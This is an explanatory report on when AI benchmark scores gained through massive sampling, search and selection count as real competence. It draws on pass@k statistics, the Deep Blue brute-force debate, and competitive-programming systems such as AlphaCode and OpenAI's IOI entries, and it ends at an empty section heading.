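# When a Score Gained by Massive Sampling and Search Counts as Competence

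## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Suppose two language models (programs that write text, including computer code, one small piece at a time) get the same hard programming problem. The first writes a correct program on its first try and on nearly every later try. The second writes 10,000 programs, 9,999 of them wrong, and automatic tests identify the one that works. Many evaluations of AI systems count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they would give both models the same score.

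People disagree about what the second model has shown. The disagreement now matters more, because developers can raise many scores simply by paying for more computation while the model answers, and because companies and governments rely on those scores to judge what good or harm a model could do. How much one success in thousands is worth also depends on the use. In May 2026 a model from the company OpenAI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed nearly 80 years earlier. After verifying the proof, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computation. A low rate would not have made the result less valuable, since a proof has to be found only once. Programming is usually different because, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pass@k*, engineers give a coding agent one run at a task, not fifty,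 and that run has to work.

This report distinguishes a score, a capability and competence. A score is the measured result on a test, under whatever conditions the test allowed. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including a budget that limits the text, attempts, time or money it may use on one task. Competence, the disputed notion, is an ability that belongs to the system and is not an effect of many tries or outside help. The model with one success in 10,000 tries has a high score and the capability to solve the problem given 10,000 tries and a set of tests, but people disagree about whether it is competent.

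### Samples, search and selection

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a system uses to answer questions after training. It is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes. Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer every time. Each complete attempt is called a sample. Search uses the same computation more selectively. The system explores many candidate moves, steps or answers and keeps the promising ones, as a chess program does.

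Many samples are of little use without a way to choose among them. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, another model, or a set of unit tests (small automatic checks that run a program and compare its output with the right one). Selection is the choice of which sample to submit. A system has oracle feedback if it receives truthful information about whether an answer is correct, which helps a lot but is seldom available outside a test.

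Most of the gain from repeated sampling can depend on how the final answer is selected. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of them with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5%, but counting this as the score assumes that the unit tests used for grading also select the answer. When the researchers instead submitted the sample the model had rated most probable, the score was 44.5%. About 33 points of the 40-point gain therefore depended on using the grading tests to select the answer. A better selection method would have preserved more of the gain, though real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers.

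### Many attempts or one long one

Developers can spend a large budget in two ways. In parallel spending, the system makes many independent attempts. In serial spending, it makes one long attempt in which later steps build on earlier ones, so it can notice and fix mistakes. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the faulty line is spending serially. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes tree search, which branches into several continuations and extends the best, as a hybrid of the two.

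The distinction between serial and parallel attempts matters for competence because people ordinarily count noticing and repairing mistakes as a large part of skill. A fresh attempt that ignores 500 earlier failures looks more like another lottery ticket. The evidence is mixed on whether serial attempts are also more effective. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks requiring many consecutive steps, letting a model reason at length brought substantial gains, while a majority vote over parallel answers using the same number of tokens brought only a marginal one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found nearly the reverse on mathematics problems with three small reasoning models. Pushing a model to keep thinking could lower its accuracy, and with 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts gave about 22% more accuracy than one prolonged attempt. One likely reason is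 that models working serially often return to the same answers instead of exploring new ones, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports.

The kind of task seems to explain part of the conflict. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran recent models with large inference budgets for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Parallel attempts helped most on plain question-and-answer tests and least on tests where the model works in a computer environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions. During a long attempt in such an environment, the model can respond to new information such as error messages, whereas a model that only rereads its own reasoning may find nothing new.

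### What pass@k measures

The standard measure for parallel spending is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. A single try then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries, and it needs about 46,000 tries to reach 99%. The table below applies the formula to several success rates. Three of them (0.9, 0.17 and 0.005) are the rates Chen and colleagues give for three example problems in their test.

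| Chance that one try succeeds | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 (a blind guess among four options) | 94.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 84.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

As the number of tries, k, grows, large differences between systems disappear from the score. At 100 tries, a system that succeeds on 17% of individual tries scores almost the same as one that succeeds on 90%.

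A test contains many problems, each with its own p, and the reported score is the average of pass@k over all of them. This average hides how much p varies between problems. The main Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. If its chance had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Nearly a third stayed unsolved, so the chances must have been very uneven, with many problems on which Codex almost never succeeded.

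In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate it. They draw n samples for a problem and count the number c that are correct. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives too low a result on average. It amounts to drawing k samples from the pile and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can turn up twice. They took the measure itself from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues (2019) and supplied an estimator without the bias:

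pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Any group of k independent samples has probability (1 − p)^k of containing no correct one, so the expected share equals that probability and the estimate is right on average. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass. The estimator gives a pass@10 of 0.948, and the obvious method gives 0.944. The gap is wider when n is small compared with k.

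The formula holds only if the n samples are complete and independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluators who mistakenly apply it to a single program, setting n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that the program passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 unit tests is wrong, yet this misuse gives it a "pass@5" of 0.976. Even when used correctly, the formula needs a lot of data. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ranked eleven models on competition mathematics and found that on two of the four problem sets the pass@k rankings often had not settled after 80 tries per question.

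### From a rising score to a "solved" task

A capability curve plots the score against the budget. Many such curves keep rising for as long as anyone keeps paying, and some people draw a strong conclusion from this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The score rises steadily as the system gets more compute.
2. So only compute separates the system from full marks.
3. Compute gets cheaper.
4. So the capability is, for practical purposes, solved.

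The argument has some support. Evaluators have often set budgets too low and mistaken the limit of the budget for the limit of the model. McFadyen and colleagues compare this to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats any score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. Predictions that scores would soon level off as budgets grew have also failed. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the team behind RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was confident that the models of the time would hit a ceiling, but the team collected more data and found no leveling off.

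Still, a rising score proves very little by itself, because guessing also produces one. On a test with four options per question, a model that picks at random scores 25% with one try, 44% with two, 76% with five and 94% with ten. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results, and McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from one of their tests. Open questions are harder to guess, but it is still possible. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the ground that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by chance.

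A monkey at a typewriter is an even better example, because its score rises steadily over an enormous range of tries. In a spelling test of ten words, running from one letter long to ten, the monkey tries each word by hitting the right number of keys at random on a 26-letter keyboard. It needs about 26 tries for the first word, 676 for the second, 17,576 for the third and 141 trillion for the tenth. Its expected score therefore goes up by about ten points out of 100 each time the number of tries grows 26-fold. On a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the budget, as is usual for inference compute, the score follows close to a straight line towards full marks, even though the monkey never learns to spell.

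Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the same point about real systems. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute, which is how brute force typically behaves. More refined methods can also need exponentially more compute, so Ord argues that the published charts for OpenAI's reasoning models of that time could not show whether the models were brute force. A steeper line or a higher ceiling than brute force reaches would be evidence of something better, but readers can see either one only if the brute-force curve is on the same chart.

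The rest of the argument predicts that a system needs only more compute to reach full marks. That prediction fails wherever scores stop rising as compute increases. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The prediction also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer once the system has produced it.

Ord (2025) reports that when he called one of OpenAI's results too expensive to be impressive, many people replied that the cost would soon drop. He puts the trend at roughly a factor of four a year, counting both better algorithms and cheaper hardware, which would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. But METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, cites a finding that while any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper over time, the best available performance keeps getting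 more expensive. Lower prices also don't add skill. If prices fell by a factor of four a year, the monkey's budget would cover one more letter about every two years and four months, even if the monkey typed no better than before.

### What to ask of each case

A score gained by heavy sampling should first be compared with what guessing or blind search would get from the same number of tries. On a four-option test, guessing that many times would also find almost every answer, so the score is little evidence of competence. For a long computer program, even one success in 10,000 tries may be far above chance, because almost no random strings of characters are working programs.

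It also matters whether the system itself picks out the right answer. If it chooses its own final answer, or writes and runs its own tests, that selection is part of what it can do. A score that relies on a hidden answer key to select the right answer is only partly due to the system.

METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. This gives the expected price of one correct answer if the system keeps trying until it succeeds. At two cents a try and one success in 10,000, a correct answer costs $200 on average, which could be a good price. But METR adds that a full account should include every expense, and checking the answers is one. If a person has to spend $10 of working time on each candidate, checking adds about $100,000 to that average.

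The last question is whether the cost falls, and why. Under the formula, it can fall in two ways. Each attempt can become cheaper, which leaves the system as unreliable as before, or each attempt can become more likely to succeed, which means the system itself has become better at the task. In the second case, a later model may eventually do on its first try what an earlier one did once in 10,000 tries.

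## Deep Blue and chess by brute force

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. The machine examined more than 100 million positions a second. Many observers attributed the victory to brute force, meaning sheer computation, and denied that it showed any intelligence.

Chess is a cleaner case than most language model tests in one respect, because a chess program isn't told during a game whether a move is right and cannot take a move back. Deep Blue had to commit to one move each turn using its own scoring of the positions it examined, no matter how many there were. It therefore won without oracle feedback or repeated tries at the same game, and the dispute is about whether so much search can count as skill.

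### How a chess program searches

A chess program treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each reply branches again. A single move by one player is called a half-move, or ply. No computer can follow every branch to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for one side. A very simple one subtracts the total value of Black's pieces from the total value of White's, so +1 means White is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn.

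Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program looks two half-moves ahead. The evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these scores:

| White's move | After Black's 1st reply | After the 2nd | After the 3rd | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +1 | −2 |
| C | +4 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The basic method, minimax, assumes that both players choose what is best for them. Black wants a low score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White then picks the move with the highest value, which is A. Moves B and C could lead to the two best positions for White, but Black would never allow them.

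Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Once the program has calculated that A guarantees +1, it evaluates the first reply to B and gets −2. Black can hold B to −2 or lower, so B cannot be better than A and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +4, but the second gives 0, which rules out C as well. The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine.

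Alpha-beta pruning saves far more work as the search gets deeper. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 5 × 10^17 sequences of 12 half-moves, and checking them all at 200 million positions a second would take about 84 years. If the program always tried the best move first, pruning would reduce this to about 1.5 billion sequences, or seven seconds. Real programs fall somewhere in between, depending on how well they choose which moves to try first, so even the simplest practical search relies on a little chess knowledge.

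### The 1997 machine

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by three of the machine's designers, describes a system of 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves of the tree and handed the resulting positions to the others. These searched a little further and left the last four or five half-moves to the chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole system searched about 200 million positions a second in quiet positions and about 100 million in tactical ones, and it averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the match. Coordinating so many chips was inefficient, and the designers estimate that the full machine achieved only 8% to 12% of the speedup that perfect use of every chip would have given.

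Deep Blue's search was only partly brute force. In three minutes, the average time for a move, it searched all lines to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and it used search extensions to follow some lines much further. When a move left the opponent with only one or two sensible replies, the program gave that line some credit, and a line with enough credit was searched more deeply. In two test positions the longest lines ran to an estimated 40 half-moves. The extensions reduced the depth of the rest of the search by about two half-moves, but the designers thought this worthwhile because strong human players calculate forcing lines further than any uniform search could reach.

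The evaluation function also did far more than count pieces. It recognized about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated relationships between pieces. For example, a rook is more valuable on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue's designers added a rule that a pawn counts as only half an obstacle if it may be able to capture an enemy pawn, since the capture could open the file. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critical in the second game of the match. The designers set most of the features and their weights by hand. Grandmasters also prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the machine toward moves that strong players had favored.

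Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. That knowledge can still count as competence, because human players also learn from books and teachers, and Deep Blue had to apply it by itself during the game.

### What a doubling of speed buys

The cost of looking further ahead depends on the effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies for each extra half-move. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, contributed two separate commentaries on the match. In one of them, the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata put Deep Blue's branching factor at perhaps four or five after pruning and extensions. If the factor is b, a search of N positions reaches a depth of about log N / log b. Doubling the speed therefore adds log 2 / log b half-moves, which for b = 4.5 is:

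0.693 / 1.504 ≈ 0.46

Searching one half-move deeper requires 4.5 times the speed, and searching two deeper requires about 20 times. Depth grows with the logarithm of speed, the same pattern as in the monkey's spelling test, so the value of search depends on how much playing strength each half-move adds.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, was the first to measure this by having a program play against itself. He and Joe Condon had built the chess computer Belle, which cost $17,000 and examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson had Belle play matches against a copy of itself that looked one half-move less far ahead. The results are in Elo points, the standard rating scale in chess, on which a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64% and a player rated 200 points higher about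 76%. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Thompson's 1982 experiment covered depths of three to eight half-moves and showed an average gain of 246 points per half-move, with no sign of leveling off. A second experiment, in 1983, gave 217 points. At 0.46 half-moves per doubling of speed, each doubling was therefore worth 100 to 113 points.

Results like these made speed look like a reliable route to the world championship. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu plots rating against search depth for Belle and its successors, with a target zone for Deep Blue at the upper end.

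Heinz objects that Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, when about 1,000 are needed to detect whether the gains from deeper search are shrinking. He therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, with one side searching one half-move deeper than the other. Going from six half-moves to seven added 169 rating points, but going from 11 to 12 added only 84. The deeper side lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth, but as depth increased it won less often and drew more often. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for shrinking gains than Heinz had stated.

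The gains from deeper search also depend on the program's chess knowledge. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how returns diminished depended on the quality of the evaluation function. The self-play experiments still show that search adds real strength, because both versions of the program in each match had the same chess knowledge, and the one that searched deeper could win only by using it better.

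### Speed or knowledge

Simon and Munakata used the branching factor to argue that chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996, when an earlier version lost to Kasparov by 4–2. The machine's speed had doubled, which added less than half of a half-move to its search depth. But Kasparov and the grandmasters watching the rematch noticed a qualitative change, especially in how much the machine's play varied with the kind of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that such a small increase in depth could not explain this change.

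The designers' account supports them. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and many of the new ones addressed weaknesses found in the games against Kasparov or in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

The match results cannot show how much each change contributed. Taken at face value, going from 2–4 to 3.5–2.5 is a gain of about 180 Elo points. Doubling the speed would account for about 40 of those points at Heinz's rate for the greatest depth he tested, and about 113 at Thompson's highest rate. But if Kasparov had won just one of the games he lost in 1997, the gain would have been only about 60 points, and doubling the speed would account for most or all of it at either rate. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who wrote the other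 commentary, credited the victory to "brute calculating ability" and said that Kasparov had prepared poorly.

It is also easier to explain why Deep Blue improved on its 1996 version than why it was so strong overall. ChipTest, the first computer in the series that led to Deep Blue, examined 50,000 positions a second in 1986. Deep Blue was up to 4,000 times faster, enough to search about five and a half half-moves deeper at a branching factor of 4.5. The evaluation function also became much richer over those years, so we cannot tell from the project's history how much each change contributed. Hsu thought speed seemed necessary but might not be enough. His example was Deep Thought, an earlier machine in the series, which played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in long matches, where a human opponent has time to find a program's weaknesses and keep exploiting them.

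The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite lesson from the match. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) writes that "massive, deep search" beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to program human understanding of chess. He sees the same pattern in the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in human knowledge helps at first, but general methods that can use ever more computation eventually overtake it. He writes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, though he notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue.

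In a reply, Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and cites the rule about rooks and pawns as an example of the expert knowledge it contained. He guesses that the approach of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Nielsen seems right about the machine, but this does not refute Sutton, who accepts that human knowledge helps in the short run. Sutton's claim is about which research methods win over decades, not about whether a program that wins by search is competent.

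### The argument over blind search

Some critics thought no amount of success at chess would show intelligence. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996), a New York Times report published in The Spokesman-Review after the first match, collected several of their views. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He thought human intelligence requires consciousness. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once believed chess required thought and now realized it did not.

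Hofstadter's objection is more useful for judging test scores because it concerns what the test measures. People had treated chess as a measure of deep thinking because the humans who played it well were deep thinkers. If a machine can play well by other means, its results are little evidence that it thinks deeply, though they are still good evidence of its skill at chess.

Simon disagreed with both critics and was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. He saw selectivity, a sense of where to look and what to ignore, as the mark of thought in problem solving. Deep Blue could discard useless moves without examining everything that followed from them. Simon argued that human players do the same, with more selectivity and less brute force. He admitted that he had misjudged the balance between the two. In 1957 he had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, expecting it to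 rely mainly on selectivity.

By that standard, Deep Blue was still very unlike a human player. Simon and Munakata estimate that it examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, while a grandmaster almost certainly never considers more than 1,000 branches. Much of its selectivity came from alpha-beta pruning, which discards moves by comparing numbers and would work equally well in any two-player game of this type. The search extensions are better evidence for Simon's view, because they made Deep Blue search further along forcing lines, which strong players also study most deeply.

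The computer scientist Drew McDermott accepted that Deep Blue was not really intelligent but rejected the usual reason. Commentators were saying that the machine merely searched "blindly" through millions of moves without understanding them. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, answers with an argument about explanation:

1. A real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Otherwise it leaves something intelligent unexplained.
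2. This presumably applies to the brain, where no single operation of a neuron shows any intelligence.
3. So the steps of a truly intelligent computer, if one ever exists, will look just as blind as Deep Blue's.
4. So the blindness of the steps cannot show that a machine lacks intelligence.

McDermott adds that people are poor judges of how they think. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. He is unaware of doing this, so the right move "just occurs" to him and observers call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, everyone could see how laborious they were. McDermott thinks that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. In his view, the machine's weakness is its narrowness. It could win a game of chess but could not recognize a chess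 piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards.

The argument answers a bad objection, but it does not establish that Deep Blue was competent. Every process consists of unintelligent steps, including a monkey's typing or an imaginary machine's looking up each answer in a gigantic table, so something else has to distinguish the skilled ones. Deep Blue's narrowness counts against general intelligence, but a player who can only play chess may still be very good at it. A better indication of competence is how much search a program needs to reach a given level, and later programs needed far less than Deep Blue.

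### How the price fell

Vladimir Kramnik, who became world champion after Kasparov, made an early comparison of Deep Blue with the program Deep Fritz while preparing for a match against Fritz. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* by Müller and Schaeffer (2018), he describes going through the 1997 games with Fritz running on an ordinary laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the position required deep calculation, and it usually found a slightly better one when the choice depended on positional judgment. Kramnik had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger, and he came to think that Kasparov was still the better player and had lost his nerve.

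This is one expert's impression of six games, but few people were better qualified to judge. If Kramnik was right, good software could replace most of Deep Blue's hardware within a few years of the match. To that extent, Deep Blue's enormous search substituted for skill that its designers did not yet know how to program.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tried to quantify the difference. He ran Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016, with less and less computation and estimated that it would match Kasparov on a 486 processor from 1994, an ordinary desktop chip. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he repeated the estimate using measured search speeds instead of general figures for processor speed. His new, more modest estimate was that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, about nine years before contemporary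 programs reached it on PCs.

Hippke's later measurements also show how much search the program still needed:

| Positions searched per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating was about 2850, so Stockfish 8 needed roughly 100,000 positions per move to match him. At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, more than 150,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because programs count positions differently and ratings from games between computers may not match human ones. But even if nine-tenths of Deep Blue's positions were wasted, the ratio would still be over 15,000. The difference came from better software, which needed fewer positions to play at the same level. Cheaper hardware cannot explain it, because that only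 lowers the cost of examining each position.

Search was still necessary, however. When Hippke cut Stockfish to 4,300 positions per move, it fell to the level of a good amateur. Developers also used search to make the program. They test changes by having it play thousands of fast games, so much of the computation that improves its play happens long before any match.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) took this much further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* by training a program to play without looking ahead at all. They took positions from 10 million online games and had a newer version of Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these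 estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

The largest network earned a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorized the answers. Search was a source of this network's skill, because it learned entirely from the judgments of a program that searches. After training, it could play well without searching.

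The network was weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it, with a rating of 2299 against other programs compared with Stockfish's 2713. It made occasional tactical mistakes, and it sometimes wandered in winning positions because several moves looked equally good. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the moves when the game was practically won, so the network still relied on a little outside search. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network alone reached a rating of 2418 in their tournament, and adding a modest search raised that to 2858.

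## Competitive programming from a million samples to fifty submissions

Deep Blue had to commit to each move without learning whether it was right. In a programming contest, an automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Contestants can fix a failed program and submit it again, though the rules penalize wrong submissions or cap their number. An AI system can write thousands of times more programs than the rules let it submit, so its result depends on how good its programs are, how well it chooses among them, and how many the judge will check.

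### AlphaCode's million programs

AlphaCode, built by DeepMind, was the first AI system to hold its own against human contestants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, tested it on ten recent contests from Codeforces, a website that holds regular competitions. Each problem has a written description and a few example tests, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. AlphaCode handled a problem in four steps:

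1. A language model writes up to a million programs. Half are in Python and half in C++, and the prompts include random topic labels and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
2. The system runs every program on the example tests and discards the ones that fail, which is about 99% of them.
3. Thousands of programs can remain, and many do the same thing in slightly different code. A second model therefore writes extra test inputs. Nobody has the right outputs for these, but the system can still group programs that produce the same outputs as each other. Each group is a cluster.
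4. The system submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest cluster worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways.

AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of contestants, slightly below the middle of the field. Without the limit of ten submissions, it ranked in the top 48.8%, but it used 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4. Under contest rules, then, the extra help from the judge improved its rank only slightly. Wrong submissions still carried a penalty, so the rank doesn't fully show what its pool of programs contained.

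On about 10% of problems, none of AlphaCode's programs passed even the example tests. Sampling doesn't help when the model's chance of solving a problem is practically zero, which partly explains AlphaCode's limits. On the other problems, it did far better than blind search.

The returns on extra samples followed the same logarithmic pattern as search depth in chess. On a separate set of problems, the best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, or about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. Clustering reduced the number of samples the model needed to solve 31.8% of the problems from a million to 100,000. Li and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could reach a given score with far fewer samples.

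DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 followed in 2023. It also generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. With a stronger model and better ranking of candidates, it outperformed about 85% of contestants.

### Three scores from one pool of programs

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for high school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth 100 points, over two days. Each problem is divided into subtasks, most of which make the problem easier by restricting the input. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

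OpenAI entered the 2024 olympiad with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method much like AlphaCode's. The system generated 10,000 programs (per subtask according to one passage, per problem according to another) and clustered them by their outputs on test inputs the model had written. It then ranked the clusters using the example tests, the model's own tests and a learned scoring function. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

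The results show unusually clearly what each part of the system contributed:

| What o1-ioi submitted for each problem | Score |
|---|---|
| 50 programs at random from the pool (average) | 156 |
| 50 programs chosen by the selection method | 213 |
| 10,000 programs, with no selection | 362.14 |

The last row shows that the model had generated gold-medal programs that the system failed to select. Choosing at random would have scored 206 points less than that row. The selection method recovered 57 of those points, a little more than a quarter. The other 149 appeared only when the judge checked thousands of programs per problem and kept the best.

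Even the two lower scores depend partly on the judge, which counts the best of the 50 submissions on every subtask, including in the random case. The selection method also used the judge's verdicts during the contest. Once a subtask was solved, the system stopped submitting programs for it and rejected candidates for harder subtasks if they disagreed with the solution that had already passed. Human contestants can use this feedback too, so 213, which placed o1-ioi in the 49th percentile, is a fair contest score. But the system had nearly unlimited oracle feedback when it scored 362.

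### A model that tests its own code

OpenAI later tested its next model, o3, on the same six problems, which were newer than the model's training data. o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 samples. The selection rule was crude, taking the samples on which the model had used the most computation.

Part of the improvement came from checking that o3 did within a single attempt. When a correct answer was hard to recognize, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the outputs, as human programmers do. OpenAI's engineers had built a cruder form of this technique into the selection method for o1-ioi, but o3 learned it through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. By the standard that a system's own checking counts as part of its ability, o3 was able to do work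 that engineers had to design for o1-ioi.

It isn't clear how much the crude selection rule added, because El-Kishky and colleagues give no score for 50 random samples from o3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a different model and a different year's problems, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277, while choosing at random scored 300. If the rule was no better than random choice for o3, nearly all of o3's advantage came from better samples.

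Results on Codeforces support the same conclusion. Without any special selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the example tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214. The newer o3 had a rating of 2724, so changing the model raised the rating more than all the engineering around o1-ioi did.

Still, 1,024 samples per problem is a large budget, since no student writes a thousand complete solutions and submits 50 of them. The result shows that o3 needed fewer samples and much less help from the judge than o1-ioi did, but not how often a single attempt would have succeeded.

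### Better selection from the same samples

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted to win gold at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks and clustered them by behavior. It then ran a tournament in which the program with the longest reasoning represented each cluster in ten matches against random opponents. A language model judged which program in each match was more likely to be correct. The clusters with the most wins supplied the submissions.

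The researchers compared several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same pool. Gold required 438.3 points.

| Selection method | Score at IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament between clusters | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster did no better than random selection here. The rule works only when correct programs are common enough to form a large cluster. On the hardest olympiad subtasks they are rare, and programs that share a popular mistake can easily outnumber them. The tournament can pick out a rare correct program because the model assesses from the code whether it would work. The tournament scored 147 points more than random selection without generating any more programs.

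Most of the difference between a middling score and a gold medal therefore came from recognizing good programs. The system did most of this itself, which makes the result more impressive than a gold medal won with unlimited submissions. The method also took a lot of compute, about 7.3 billion tokens to generate the programs and another 7.3 billion to run the tournament. The score comes from a single run and beat the gold threshold by only eight points. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, the same method averaged 332.

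The tournament also has limits. The best program was in the top 50 clusters on 35 of the 39 subtasks, but all the subtasks of a problem must share 50 submissions. The gap between the submitted score and the best score available in the pool also widened as the pool grew.

### Learning from the judge's verdicts

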